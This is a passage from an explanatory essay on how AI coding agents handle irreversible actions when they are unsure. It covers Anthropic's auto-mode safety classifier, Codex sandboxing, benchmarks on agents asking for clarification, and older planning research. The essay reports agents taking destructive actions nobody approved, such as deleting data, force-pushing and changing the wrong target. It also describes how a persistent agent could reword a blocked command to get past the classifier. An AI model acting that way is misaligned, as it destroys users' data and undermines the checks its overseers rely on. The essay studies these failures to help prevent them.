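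The classifier also treats the user's instruction to leave customer records alone as a reason to block, and the agent can't lift that restriction by deciding that some condition has been met. But the classifier rereads the instruction in the conversation each time instead of using a stored rule, so the restriction can disappear if Claude Code condenses a long conversation and drops that message. For a hard guarantee, Anthropic advises users to add a deny rule, which blocks particular tools or commands. To write one that covers the customer records, the user would have to know which volumes hold them.

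#### How often is the classifier wrong?

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real overeager actions that employees had refused or somebody had flagged afterwards.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| After the fast filter | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| After both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage cuts false alarms from about one harmless action in 12 to one in 250, but it also lets through some overeager actions that the filter had caught. The 17% is about 9 of the 52 actions, and with a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample includes only actions that somebody noticed, and the classifier may do better or worse on unnoticed ones.

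In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous, such as a deletion or a force-push (which overwrites the history of a shared branch), but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, it treated "Clean up the PR", which referred to a pull request (a proposed change to the code), as permission to force-push. In other cases, it treated the user's earlier approval of a similar action as consent. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

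These misses are also a mapping problem, because the user grants permission in their own terms and the classifier has to work out which concrete changes it covers. "Clean up the staging environment" might seem to permit deleting volume C, because C is labeled "staging". A classifier could correctly identify the deletion as irreversible and still allow it, because the user asked for something that sounds like it.

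The current rules are stricter about how the user words an approval. It has to name the action and whatever makes it dangerous, so "you can force-push" doesn't clear a block, but naming the branch as well can. An approval normally covers only one action. The default classifier has also changed from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Sonnet 5, so the rates in the table may be out of date.

Whether missing 17% is acceptable depends on the alternative. Anthropic considers auto mode a big improvement for people who had switched off all permission checks, and arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action. Few people may be that careful. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 13.6% refused the command, while auto mode blocked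 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than an engineer on a production server. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

#### What happens after a block

The session continues after a block. The agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry. After 3 blocks in a row, or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and the user has to decide. Users can't change these thresholds. When nobody was there to ask, Claude Code originally ended the run at that point. It now refuses the action and lets the agent carry on with other work.

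Retries make a freeze much less likely to paralyse the agent, but they also give a persistent agent more chances to get past it. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting past the freeze, the agent would succeed within three attempts about 43% of the time. This is only a rough illustration, because repeated attempts at the same thing are unlikely to be independent. Retrying is useful when the agent changes its planned action, but dangerous when it only rewords the command.

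### Codex draws the line by location

Codex relies more on the workspace exemption. By default, the operating system confines its commands to a sandbox in which they can write only to the workspace and can't use the network. Codex has to ask before exceeding these limits, and the user reviews these requests by default.

| Change | Claude Code in auto mode | Codex by default |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a project file | Runs | Runs |
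| Delete project files with a shell command | Classifier decides | Runs |
| Delete files in `/tmp` by wildcard | Classifier blocks it | Runs |
| Change files outside the workspace | Classifier decides | User decides |

The sandbox doesn't rely on a judgment about what the user meant, so a persuasive argument can't cause an error about consent. But it treats valuable and worthless files within the workspace the same way. The classifier can in principle distinguish them, though it sometimes gets this wrong.

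OpenAI also offers an optional mode in which another agent, instead of the user, reviews actions that would leave the sandbox. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate it with 10,000 actions from inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and weren't reviewed. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. In a separate test, the reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions, but the cases were synthetic, so the figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's.

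Neither product's exemptions would let the agent free 200 GB on its own. Codex would have to ask before deleting any of the volumes, assuming they are outside its workspace. In auto mode, the agent could probably delete A if it had created A in the same session. If it then tried to delete B, then D, then C, and the classifier blocked all three attempts, the third block would prompt the user to decide whether to delete a volume labelled "staging".

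## When does asking the user settle the question?

After the third blocked deletion, auto mode hands the decision to the user, who may know no more than the agent about what a volume labelled "staging" holds. Every question also takes some of the user's attention. So before asking, an agent should work out which answers would change its plan and whether the user is likely to have them.

### Features that could change the plan

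Zhang and colleagues reject the idea of asking about every unknown feature, which would be unbearably tedious for the user. Their robot first discards the features whose answers couldn't matter. To do this, it imagines that the user has already answered everything, so that each unknown feature is either free or locked. For each possible set of answers, it looks for the best policy that respects them. Any policy that comes out best for at least one set of answers is a *dominating policy*. If Π(L) contains the policies that leave the features in L unchanged, along with everything the robot already knows to be locked, the dominating policies are

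Γ = { the best policy in Π(L), for every set L of unknown features }.

A *relevant feature* is an unknown feature that at least one dominating policy changes.

The robot that has to reach a switch has four dominating policies, the four routes mentioned earlier. The table lists them from fastest to slowest.

| Route | Unknown features it changes |
|---|---|
| Across the carpet | Carpet |
| Past the first box | First box, inner door |
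| Past the second box | Second box, inner door |
| Around all the boxes | Inner door |

The carpet, the inner door and two of the boxes are therefore relevant. The agent does not need to ask about the third box or the outer door, because none of the best routes disturbs them, whatever the user permits.

Each unknown feature doubles the number of possible sets of answers, so the robot avoids planning for all of them. It starts with nothing locked and finds the route across the carpet. It then locks the carpet, plans again, and discovers the first box and the inner door. It keeps locking combinations of the features it has discovered until it finds no new ones. It can skip a combination if the extra locks don't affect a route it has already found to be best. For example, locking the door alone changes nothing, because the best route still crosses the carpet. In total, the robot skips 11 of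 the 16 combinations of the four relevant features.

On the server, B, C and D are all relevant, since the agent might delete any of them if it were allowed to. A sixth unmapped volume of 1 GB would be irrelevant because the others hold 100 GB each, so deleting it could never determine whether the agent reaches the 200 GB target.

### The question with the least regret

Suppose the robot may interrupt the user only once, to ask about k features. Let Q be the features it asks about and F the unknown features that the user would in fact let it change. After the answer, it may change only the features in both sets and those it already knew to be free. Let u(Q, F) be the value of its best policy at that point. The *maximum regret* of Q is

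MR(Q) = max [u(Q′, F) − u(Q, F)],

where the maximum is over every possible F and every other question Q′ about k features. This is the most the robot could lose by asking Q instead of something better. The *minimax-regret query* is the question whose maximum regret is smallest.

In an example with invented times, the user has already allowed the robot to open the inner door, so it can at least go around the boxes, which takes 10 minutes. The route across the carpet would take 4 minutes, the one past the first box 6, and the one past the second box 7. The robot may ask about one more feature.

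| Question | Worst case | Time after this question | Time after the best question | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May I dirty the carpet? | Only the first box may move | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| May I move the first box? | Only the carpet may get dirty | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| May I move the second box? | Only the carpet may get dirty | 10 | 4 | 6 |

The robot should ask about the carpet. But this calculation ignores how likely each answer is. If almost everybody objects to a dirty carpet, asking about the first box would probably save more time.

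Zhang and colleagues tested their algorithm in 1,500 trials on the earlier six-by-six grid with ten carpets. The robot lost up to one point for each uncarpeted cell it crossed, so it usually preferred the carpets, but it didn't know which of them it could dirty. Wherever they could compare the two, their algorithm found a question as good as the best one from an exhaustive search, and it scaled better as k grew. Its lead over a greedy heuristic and random choices was largest when the robot could ask about 4 carpets and 10 were relevant. When the robot could ask about nearly all the relevant carpets, even a random choice did well.

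Nobody answered any questions in this experiment. The score was worst-case regret, which a computer can calculate from the model, so the results are evidence about the search, not about how well people answer.

### When no safe plan is known

The 2018 method improves on a safe plan that the robot already has. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) covers the case where the robot has no safe plan. The robot knows the probability that each feature is free and asks about one feature at a time. It stops when it has found a safe policy that reaches the goal or proved that none exists. It has found one when it knows that all the unknown features a particular dominating policy changes are free. It has proved that none exists when it knows that every dominating policy changes at least one locked feature.

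In one of the paper's examples, two routes lead to the switch. Both routes change the same feature, which I will call a door, and each also changes a feature that the other does not, say a box.

 The user has a 50% chance of allowing the door and a 60% chance of allowing each box. It is tempting to start with a box, because a yes is more likely. But a no about the door rules out both routes, so the robot should start there. It then needs

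0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3) = 1.7

questions on average, compared with 2.24 if it starts with a box.

Finding the best order exactly takes too long when there are many features, so Zhang and colleagues score each possible question instead. The score adds the share of obstacles that a yes would remove to the share of routes that a no would rule out, each multiplied by the probability of that answer. An obstacle is a smallest set of features that blocks every route if all of them are locked, in this case either the door alone or both boxes together. The door scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.75, and each box scores 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.5, so the robot asks about the door first. On grids with 10 to 14 carpets, with 200 trials per setting, choosing questions by this score required nearly as few questions as the best possible order. With 14 carpets, computing the best order took about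 41 seconds per question.

On the server, the agent needs A and one other volume. A single yes is therefore enough, and three noes prove that it can't reach 200 GB. If each unmapped volume had an even chance of being free, the agent would ask 1.75 questions on average. Three noes are also useful, because the user then knows that they have to relax the restriction or buy more storage.

### Asking for permission or for a location

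Both methods assume that the user can classify any feature the robot asks about. This assumption works for permission to dirty a carpet, but a user may not know whether volume D holds customer records, and the model doesn't allow "I don't know" as an answer.

Both methods also assume that an answer about one feature reveals nothing about the others. Suppose the target were 300 GB, so that the agent had to delete A, B and D. If it asked for permission one volume at a time, it would need two or three questions, depending on the order. If it asked where the customer records are and the user replied "in C and E, nowhere else", that one answer would establish that R = {C, E} and clear both B and D for deletion. The advantage is smaller with the original target, because one yes is enough.

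Zhang and colleagues suggest a limited use of such connections. If all the boxes are certain to have the same status, the robot needs to ask about only one. Similarly, if the agent knew that exactly one unmapped volume held customer records, and the user confirmed that it was C, the agent would know that B and D held none.

If the user says there are records on C and E but doesn't add "and nowhere else", the agent can add C to K, but B and D remain unmapped. People often answer a question about location with the first place that comes to mind. A user who has forgotten the older records might reply "they're on E", and an agent that treated this as a complete list would clear B, C and D together. Because one answer to a location question can clear many volumes, one mistake in it can expose all of them, so it is worth asking separately whether the list is complete.

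| Question | What a correct answer settles | What the user has to know |
|---|---|---|
| May I delete B? | Permission to delete B | Whether anyone still needs B |
| Does B hold customer records? | The mapping for B | What is on B |
| Which volumes hold customer records, and is that all of them? | The mapping for every volume | Where every copy is |

Even a complete answer about location doesn't give the agent permission to delete everything else, such as an engineer's old experiments on D. If the agent needs both the mapping and permission, it has to ask for both.

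The user may also know that the records matter without knowing where they are. A sales manager who gives the instruction may never have seen a list of volumes. If the manager admits this, the agent has lost a little time and can keep the unmapped volumes frozen. It is worse if the agent asks "May I delete C, the staging volume?" and the manager says yes, making the same guess from the same label. The agent then has approval to destroy the records it was told to protect. A better request would explain that the agent hasn't looked inside C, that C may hold customer records and that the deletion may be permanent. The agent could also ask who would know where the records are.

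### What approval prompts catch

A permission prompt asks the user to approve an action the agent has already proposed. According to Anthropic, users approve 97% of these prompts in Claude Code but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. A rejected plan may also have been safe but not what the user wanted. Still, users clearly do push back on some kinds of request. Plans concern their goals, which they know well, but judging a command often requires knowledge of the system.

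The Anthropic study of 1,053 testers measured refusals directly. Partway through each session, a dangerous command replaced the text of an ordinary prompt. The command never ran, so approving it did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

The classifier blocked 89% of the commands, and adding the testers' refusals would have stopped almost no others. The testers refused 13.6%, and the classifier allowed only 6 of those. It also blocked 800 commands that the testers approved. If an objection from either had been enough to stop a command, the number stopped would have risen only from 937 to 943.

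The testers also got worse over time, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habit is a plausible explanation. But Anthropic doesn't report whether the dangerous commands were timed at random, so testers who had already seen 50 prompts may have differed in other ways, such as working faster.

The study's testers had no projects of their own at stake, and the commands were clearly dangerous. Deleting a volume labelled "staging" can look routine, so neither percentage predicts what would happen with C. The results also come from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code and published them to explain why it was making auto mode the default. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, agrees that confirmation fatigue is real but points out that auto mode would still have missed 11% of the commands.

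Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, at the level of deleting rows from a production database. A language model graded the sessions. Anthropic didn't assign users to a mode at random, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of work users did in each mode.

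These results are a reason to save questions for decisions that matter. If the agent asks about C after fifty routine prompts, the user may well approve the deletion out of habit.

### Do agents notice that they should ask?

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested in *Ambig-SWE* whether agents can tell when a task is missing information. They took 500 real software issues that human reviewers had judged well specified and had a language model write a vaguer summary of each. Agents received either the full issue or the summary, along with an instruction that allowed questions. The neutral instruction said agents could ask if anything was unclear, and the strongest said asking was critical to success.

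| Model | Correct decisions, neutral | Vague tasks missed, neutral | Correct decisions, strongest | Vague tasks missed, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% | 44% | 89% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60% | 81% | 76% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 54% | 97% | 63% | 66% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 50% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 57% | 52% | 6% |

An agent that guessed at random would be right about half the time. Under the strongest instruction, Llama rarely failed to ask about a vague task, but it also asked questions about 93% of the fully specified ones. Urging an agent to ask can therefore make it ask more often without making it better at judging when to ask. These models are old, and newer ones may do better.

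A study of server administration is closer to the case of the five volumes. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each of 69 tasks, such as deleting stale branches or restarting a service. They varied how clearly the instruction stated the action, how precisely it identified the target, and how much damage a mistake could do, but kept the system and the correct action the same. They tested five combinations of model and agent product with confirmation prompts switched off.

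Agents acted in about 71% of runs when the instruction named a unique target, and still acted in about 60% when it used a phrase like "the old one" that fitted several candidates. Among the runs in which they acted, the share that changed a wrong target rose from 9.6% with a unique target to 75.1% with an ambiguous phrase, and the share that did only what the user intended fell from 67.9% to 8.6%.

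The agents asked more often as the target became less certain, but the potential damage made almost no difference. They acted in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared or production ones. Ji and colleagues think this is because an unclear target gives the agent a list of candidates to ask about, whereas a dangerous setting doesn't point to a particular missing fact. On the server, B, C and D form such a list, so the agent has a concrete question to ask. But if it trusts the "staging" label, it won't notice that anything is missing.

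How often agents asked depended on both the model and the product. DeepSeek V4 asked in 1.7% of runs, while Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38.3% in one product and 44.5% in another. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex but only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after an analysis or a dry run. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by offering it as an explicit tool, but they didn't test this separately.

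In these tasks, the user was vague about what to change. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also tested vagueness about what the agent must not do. It ran seven versions of each of 48 tasks on every combination of five models and four agent products, for 20,160 runs. A run succeeded only if the agent finished the task without breaking a restriction.

| Restriction in the instructions | Finished the task | Kept to the restriction | Did both |
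|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

The zero is weaker evidence against those agents than it seems, because nobody had told them about the restriction. The ambiguous version is more like "leave the customer records alone", where the user states a rule but doesn't say exactly what it covers. Agents finished almost as many of these tasks as the clear ones, so completion alone would hardly show a problem.

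Huang and colleagues estimated the benefit of an answer without answering the agents' questions. They replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the same agent's average result on the fully specified task. When a restriction was ambiguous, this raised the success rate by only 3.1 points, to 36.8%. The estimate is generous because it assumes that each answer restores all the missing information, but agents seldom asked about restrictions.

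Training can make an agent ask more often. In one test, the trained agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly decided whether to ask in 83.95% of all cases. The test used general instructions, so it is only weak evidence of how an agent would act with protected data on a server.

### How much do the answers help?

When agents do ask, the answers can make a large difference. In the main experiment by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, agents had to ask questions, and a second language model with the full issue played the user. Agents resolved up to 74% more issues this way than when they worked from the summary alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full issue, while Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%.

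In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found even larger gains with newer models. Their 100 tasks come from real freelance jobs that each paid at least $4,000. The agent questions a simulated client until it is ready to write the software, then works without further help. They compared three conditions for two of their nine models.

| Model | No questions | With questions | Full requirements from the start |
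|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Measured by the share of tasks in which the software passed every test, asking questions closed 62% of the gap for GPT-5.6 Luna and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash. The agents had instructions to clarify important details, so the experiment doesn't show how often they would have asked on their own. A correct reply also didn't guarantee understanding, because agents later gave wrong answers on between 2.8% and 6.4% of the requirements that the client had fully explained, depending on the model.

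The gap is similar in everyday tasks such as shopping and returning goods. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) contains 516 tasks in which the agent has to ask for missing details, report that something is impossible or seek approval. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 41.8% of them, and in 78.1% when it was given the user's knowledge in advance, so much of the difficulty was in getting information from the user.

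An answer can also come too late. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, gave agents the missing information at fixed points instead of waiting for them to ask. In one set of tasks, agents without a clear goal succeeded in at least one of three attempts 40% of the time. Learning the goal after 10% of the work raised this to 78%, but learning it after 70% did not help. In code repair, learning about missing restrictions helped even late in the work. Agents succeeded 56% of the time without them, 81% if they learned them early, and 68% if they learned them after 90% of the work.

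An agent repairing code can correct its mistakes before handing the code in. But if an agent deletes C and then learns that the customer records were there, knowing this won't help it get them back. It has to ask before its first irreversible change to an unmapped volume, though it could safely delete A while it waits.

When asking was optional, models didn't ask at the best times. In 300 such sessions, GPT-5.2 asked in 52%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they did ask, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through the session, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's came 50% of the way through.

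In nearly all these experiments, the simulated user knew whatever the agent needed, so the gains are a poor guide to what happens when the user doesn't know which volumes hold the records. Vijayvargiya and colleagues did let their simulated user reply that it lacked the information, and found that DeepSeek-V2 wasted turns asking about technical details that a user often wouldn't know. The simulated user in Chen and colleagues' tasks deflects questions outside its knowledge with replies such as "Please decide it yourself". If the user with five volumes said that, the agent still wouldn't know what C holds.

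## What can inspecting the system establish, and what can it disturb?

When the user doesn't know what volume C holds, the agent can inspect it. If it finds even one customer record, it has to keep C. Approving a volume for deletion is harder, because the agent has to establish that nothing on it is a customer record.

### Where to look

Before it opens a single file on C, the agent can consult several other sources.

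| What the agent inspects | What it could learn about C | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| The label | Somebody once meant C for staging | What C holds now |
| Creation and ownership records | Which account created C, and when | What other accounts have put there since |
| Mounts and open files | The billing program is using C right now | Whether the files it uses are customer records |
| Configuration and code | The billing program moves invoices to C after two years | Whether anyone has also copied files there by hand |
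| A dry run of the deletion | Which volumes and snapshots the command would remove | What they contain |
| An experiment on a copy | Searches for old invoices fail once C is gone | If nothing fails, whether the experiment ever needed C |

Creation records are most useful for volume A. The agent believes it created A, and a log entry showing the agent's account and session would confirm that.

A volume is *mounted* when the operating system has attached it to a directory so that programs can use it. An unmounted volume may be abandoned, or it may be an archive that somebody opens once a year for an audit.

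Configuration and code show why records are where they are, so they are often better evidence than a few opened files. If the billing program's settings send old invoices to `/archive`, and `/archive` is on volume C, the agent has found a nearly explicit statement of C's purpose. But no settings file would list an export that an engineer copied to volume B by hand two years ago.

A dry run prints what a command would do without doing it. From this the agent can learn which state the command would change, but not which state holds what it must protect. The agent that tried to delete a file named "~" could have run `echo ~` first, which prints the path of the home directory.

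To experiment, the agent copies the server, deletes C from the copy, and watches what breaks. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes sandboxes that make this easier by taking snapshots of the agent's environment and rolling back to them. However, rolling back restores only what is inside the sandbox. If the copied billing program can still reach the real email server, it may send customers real invoices, which rolling back can't recall. The copy also contains customer records, so the agent has to protect it too.

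### Why finding nothing proves little

Suppose C has 10,000 files and 50 of them hold customer records. If the agent opens 20 files at random, it has about a 90% chance of missing all 50. It would have to open about 880 to reduce that chance to 1%. If all the records are in one large database file, an agent that opens 880 files would still miss it 91% of the time.

Searching every file for something like an email address is better, but the search can miss records too. Say the agent thinks there is an even chance that C holds customer records, and that its search would find them 80% of the time if they were there. Say also that it never raises a false alarm. If the search finds nothing, the chance that C holds records is

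(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/6,

or about 17%. That is a real improvement on 50%, but few companies would accept a one in six chance of losing their older records to free 100 GB.

A search that finds no customer records proves that the volume holds none only if it could not have missed any. It must cover everything on the volume and recognise a customer record in any form, including compressed and encrypted ones. The volume must also not change during or after the search.

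### Complete knowledge of one place

Golden, Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *Omnipotence Without Omniscience*, gave a planner a way to record where it had looked exhaustively. The planner, XII, controlled a softbot on UNIX. When it ran `ls -a` in the directory `/tex`, it learned that `paper.tex` and `proofs.tex` were there, and also that no other file was. It couldn't store the second fact as a list, because there is no end to the names of files that aren't in a directory. So it stored a formula instead:

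LCW(parent.dir(f, /tex)).

LCW stands for *local closed-world* knowledge. In general, LCW(φ) means that every true instance of φ is among the facts the agent has recorded. Here it means that if any file f is in `/tex`, the agent has a record of it. To find out whether some fact is true, the agent then goes through these steps:

1. If it has recorded the fact as true or false, it uses that.
2. If it hasn't, but an LCW formula covers the fact, the fact is false.
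3. Otherwise the fact is unknown.

Golden and colleagues apply step 2 only where an action has returned an exhaustive answer, so the agent learns nothing about `/papers` from a full listing of `/tex`. Under the closed-world assumption, the agent would apply step 2 to everything.

To clear volume D, the agent needs more than a list of its files. Writing on(f, D) for "file f is on D" and customer(f) for "f holds customer data", it needs

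LCW(on(f, D) ∧ customer(f)).

Listing every directory on D gives the agent LCW(on(f, D)). The agent then has to classify each file. If none holds customer data, D is no longer unmapped and the agent can rule it out, but B remains as unknown as before. An exhaustive listing is also hard to get. `ls -a` lists one directory but not the contents of its subdirectories. If an administrator has mounted another disk on a directory in D, the listing shows that disk's files instead of the ones D holds there.

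The agent can also lose this knowledge. In the example by Golden and colleagues, the agent knows the length of every file in `/papers`. Compressing one of them makes its length unknown, and so does moving in a new file unless the agent checks that file's length. Moving a file out does no harm, because the agent still knows the lengths of the remaining files. If a backup program adds a file to D, the agent can restore its complete knowledge by inspecting that one file.

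It can do so only if it knows the file has arrived. XII assumes that nothing changes without its knowledge, or at least that the world changes more slowly than XII plans and acts. The softbot relaxed this assumption by giving its beliefs expiry dates.

Golden and colleagues tested LCW on two sets of file searches and relocations. Without it, the softbot could not determine that a further look was pointless.

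| Problem set | Version | Plans examined | Steps executed | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 problems, 13 solvable | With LCW | 420 | 55 | 109 |
| 22 problems, 13 solvable | Without LCW | 3,707 | 724 | 966 |
| 14 problems, all solvable | With LCW | 373 | 55 | 94 |
| 14 problems, all solvable | Without LCW | 1,002 | 140 | 160 |

The gap in the first set is probably larger than it appears, because the softbot without LCW ran out of time on eight of those problems. It kept searching for files that didn't exist, while the softbot with LCW could give up quickly. An agent searching D for customer records also needs a way to know when it has finished, since there may be none to find.

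Two later papers improved the logic. *Efficient Reasoning using the Local Closed-World Assumption*, by Doherty, Lukaszewicz and Szalas, gave a tractable method for drawing every valid conclusion from such knowledge. *Efficient Open World Reasoning for Planning* (Babaian and Schmolze, 2006) handled domains where the full set of objects is unknown. Neither can help an agent whose listing was incomplete to begin with.

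### Finding a file by renaming another

Suppose the agent adopts the goal "have a volume with no customer records on it, then delete that volume". A classical planner treats a goal as a condition to bring about, so it could satisfy this one by erasing the customer records from volume C and then deleting C.

Etzioni, Hanks and colleagues (1992), in *An Approach to Planning with Incomplete Information*, introduced UWL, Rodney's planning language, which prevents this. It divides the effects of each command into those that change the world, marked *cause*, and those that only inform the agent, marked *observe*. Besides the hands-off constraint described earlier, it has two kinds of goal:

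- *Satisfy*: the agent may make the condition true or discover that it already is.
- *Find-out*: the agent has to learn whether the condition is true without changing it in the process.

The report on the softbot Rodney by Etzioni and colleagues shows why find-out goals are necessary. Suppose a user wants to find the file named `core-dump`. UNIX systems write such files when a program crashes, and people usually delete them to save space. If Rodney could reach the goal by any means, it might rename `paper.tex` to `core-dump`. A file with the right name would then exist, but the user would lose the paper if the next step was to delete that file. With a find-out goal, Rodney has to search the disk without renaming any files until it finds the right one.

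The same mistake is possible whenever an instruction identifies its target by a property the agent can change. An agent told to delete only volumes labelled "staging" could relabel B, and one told to delete only volumes that no program uses could stop the programs using B.

Find-out can be too strict, however. A user might ask the agent to find the file currently named `paper.tex` and rename it `kr.tex`. The agent has to leave the name alone while it searches and change it afterwards. Golden and Weld (1996), in *Representing Sensing Actions*, addressed this in SADL, a successor to UWL, with a goal marked *initially*, which refers to the moment when the user gave the instruction. The agent must learn what was true at that moment and may then change it.

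The agent's goal should be to find a volume that held no customer records when the user gave the instruction. If the agent later moves the records from C to A, C still doesn't qualify.

### Acting first and checking afterwards

Other planners had the opposite problem of requiring too much knowledge in advance. Many of them allowed an action only if the agent already knew it would have the intended effect. Golden (1998), in *Leap Before You Look*, points out that this makes searching impossible. Running `ls /papers` will find `aips.tex` only if the file is in `/papers`, so the agent would have to know where the file was before it could look for it. Likewise, an agent couldn't dial 31-24-15 to test whether it opens a safe without already knowing the combination.

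Golden's planner, PUCCINI, lets the agent assume that a condition holds, act, and then verify the assumption by observing. The agent may not rely on the result until it has verified the assumption. In one of his examples, the agent sends a document to the printer with `lpr`, which reports nothing about the job, and then runs `lpq` to check whether the job is in the queue.

Golden gave three versions of PUCCINI the same ten goals. The full version could reach all ten. A second, which could verify an assumption only before or during the action that relied on it, could reach eight. The third, which could make no such assumptions, could reach two. Golden concedes that the last comparison is unfair, because he had written the descriptions of commands such as `ls` for a planner that could make assumptions. XII, which used its own descriptions, could reach four of the seven goals he could give it.

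This approach suits actions that do no harm when the assumption is false. If `aips.tex` isn't in `/papers`, the agent has wasted one directory listing. Golden adds that trying every combination would be a bad idea if the safe had an alarm. Deleting a volume is worse still. If the agent deletes C on the assumption that it holds no customer records, it can't inspect C afterwards to check whether that was true.

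### Inferring what a program touches

Opening the files on C shows what is there but not which programs rely on it. The agent can sometimes learn that by analysing the programs' code. *Compositional Shape Analysis by means of Bi-Abduction* (Calcagno, Distefano and colleagues, 2011) presents a method that infers which memory a procedure needs. The method requires neither a hand-written specification of the procedure nor the rest of the program. The paper calls the memory a procedure accesses its *footprint*.

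*Abduction* means inferring a missing assumption. Suppose a proof has established A, and the next step requires G. The tool looks for an M such that

A ∗ M ⊢ G,

where ⊢ means that the right side follows from the left, and ∗ joins separate pieces of memory, as in the frame rule. M describes memory that the step needs but the proof hasn't accounted for.

Here is a slightly simplified version of their example:

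```
node *p(node *y) {
    node *x = malloc(sizeof(node));
    x->next = NULL;
    foo(x, y);
    return x;
}
```

The tool already has a specification for `foo`. Before the call, x and y must point to two separate linked lists, written list(x) ∗ list(y). After the call, only list(x) is guaranteed. The tool knows nothing yet about `p`, so it starts by assuming that `p` needs no memory and works through the code:

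1. After the first two lines, x points to one new cell that leads nowhere, so A is x ↦ nil.
2. The call to `foo` requires list(x) ∗ list(y). The single cell counts as a list of length one, which takes care of x, but nothing takes care of y.
3. The tool therefore has to solve x ↦ nil ∗ M ⊢ list(x) ∗ list(y), and a sensible answer is M = list(y).
4. It adds list(y) to what `p` requires from its callers. After the call it has list(x), and `p` returns x, so `p` returns a list.

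The "bi" in *bi-abduction* refers to a second unknown. Suppose `p` had also allocated a cell z that `foo` never uses. The tool then solves

A ∗ M ⊢ G ∗ F

for both M and F. M is still list(y), and F is z ↦ nil. F is the frame, the part that `foo` leaves alone, so the tool knows that z is unchanged after the call. Calcagno and colleagues call M the *anti-frame*.

They ran a prototype on several open-source projects, one with more than three million lines of code. Their earlier tool needed preconditions, and they had sometimes studied a program for days or weeks to write them. The new tool could start immediately, although it couldn't prove anything for some procedures. Infer, a tool in the same field of analysis, has since checked large code bases at Meta for several years, according to *Shared Abduction and Biabductive Loop Acceleration* (2025).

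No algorithm can compute every footprint exactly, so the method is designed to overestimate. Its result may include memory that the procedure never touches. An overestimate is what an agent needs to rule something out, because the procedure does not touch anything outside it.

These tools analyse memory inside a program, and they wouldn't produce a list of volumes. But an agent could reason similarly about the server's scripts. If the nightly billing script calls an archiving program that needs a writable directory, the agent should check which directory it uses. The settings might show that it is C. The agent would then know that billing depends on C, and it would have a strong reason to look there for customer records. If it found no script that used C, a script it hadn't read might still do so.

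### Readings that may be wrong

A program that classifies files will sometimes get one wrong. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards, has a similar problem with *reward machines*. A reward machine is a small diagram of the stages of a task, such as "no gold yet" and "has gold", with rewards for moving between them. Certain events trigger these moves, and a *labelling function* detects those events from the raw state of the environment. The labelling function does roughly the same job as the representation mapping, and most researchers have assumed that it is perfect.

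*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its running example, a robot has to dig up gold and take it to a depot, but it can't reliably distinguish gold from worthless iron pyrite. One cell of the grid contains pyrite, but the robot is 60% confident that it contains gold.

The simplest method rounds 60% up to a yes. After one dig, the robot heads for the depot with a worthless rock. It seems wiser to keep the probability and update it with each dig:

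new belief = old belief + (1 − old belief) × 0.6.

If the robot keeps digging in the same cell, its belief that it has gold rises from zero to 60%, then 84%, then about 94%, and reaches 99% after the fifth dig. But digging there again gives no new information about whether the cell contains gold, so the belief should stay at 60%. The formula treats the digs as independent, when all five share the same possible error. Li and colleagues warn that this can lead to dangerous outcomes. They propose estimating the stage of the task directly from the whole history, which can account for links between readings like these.

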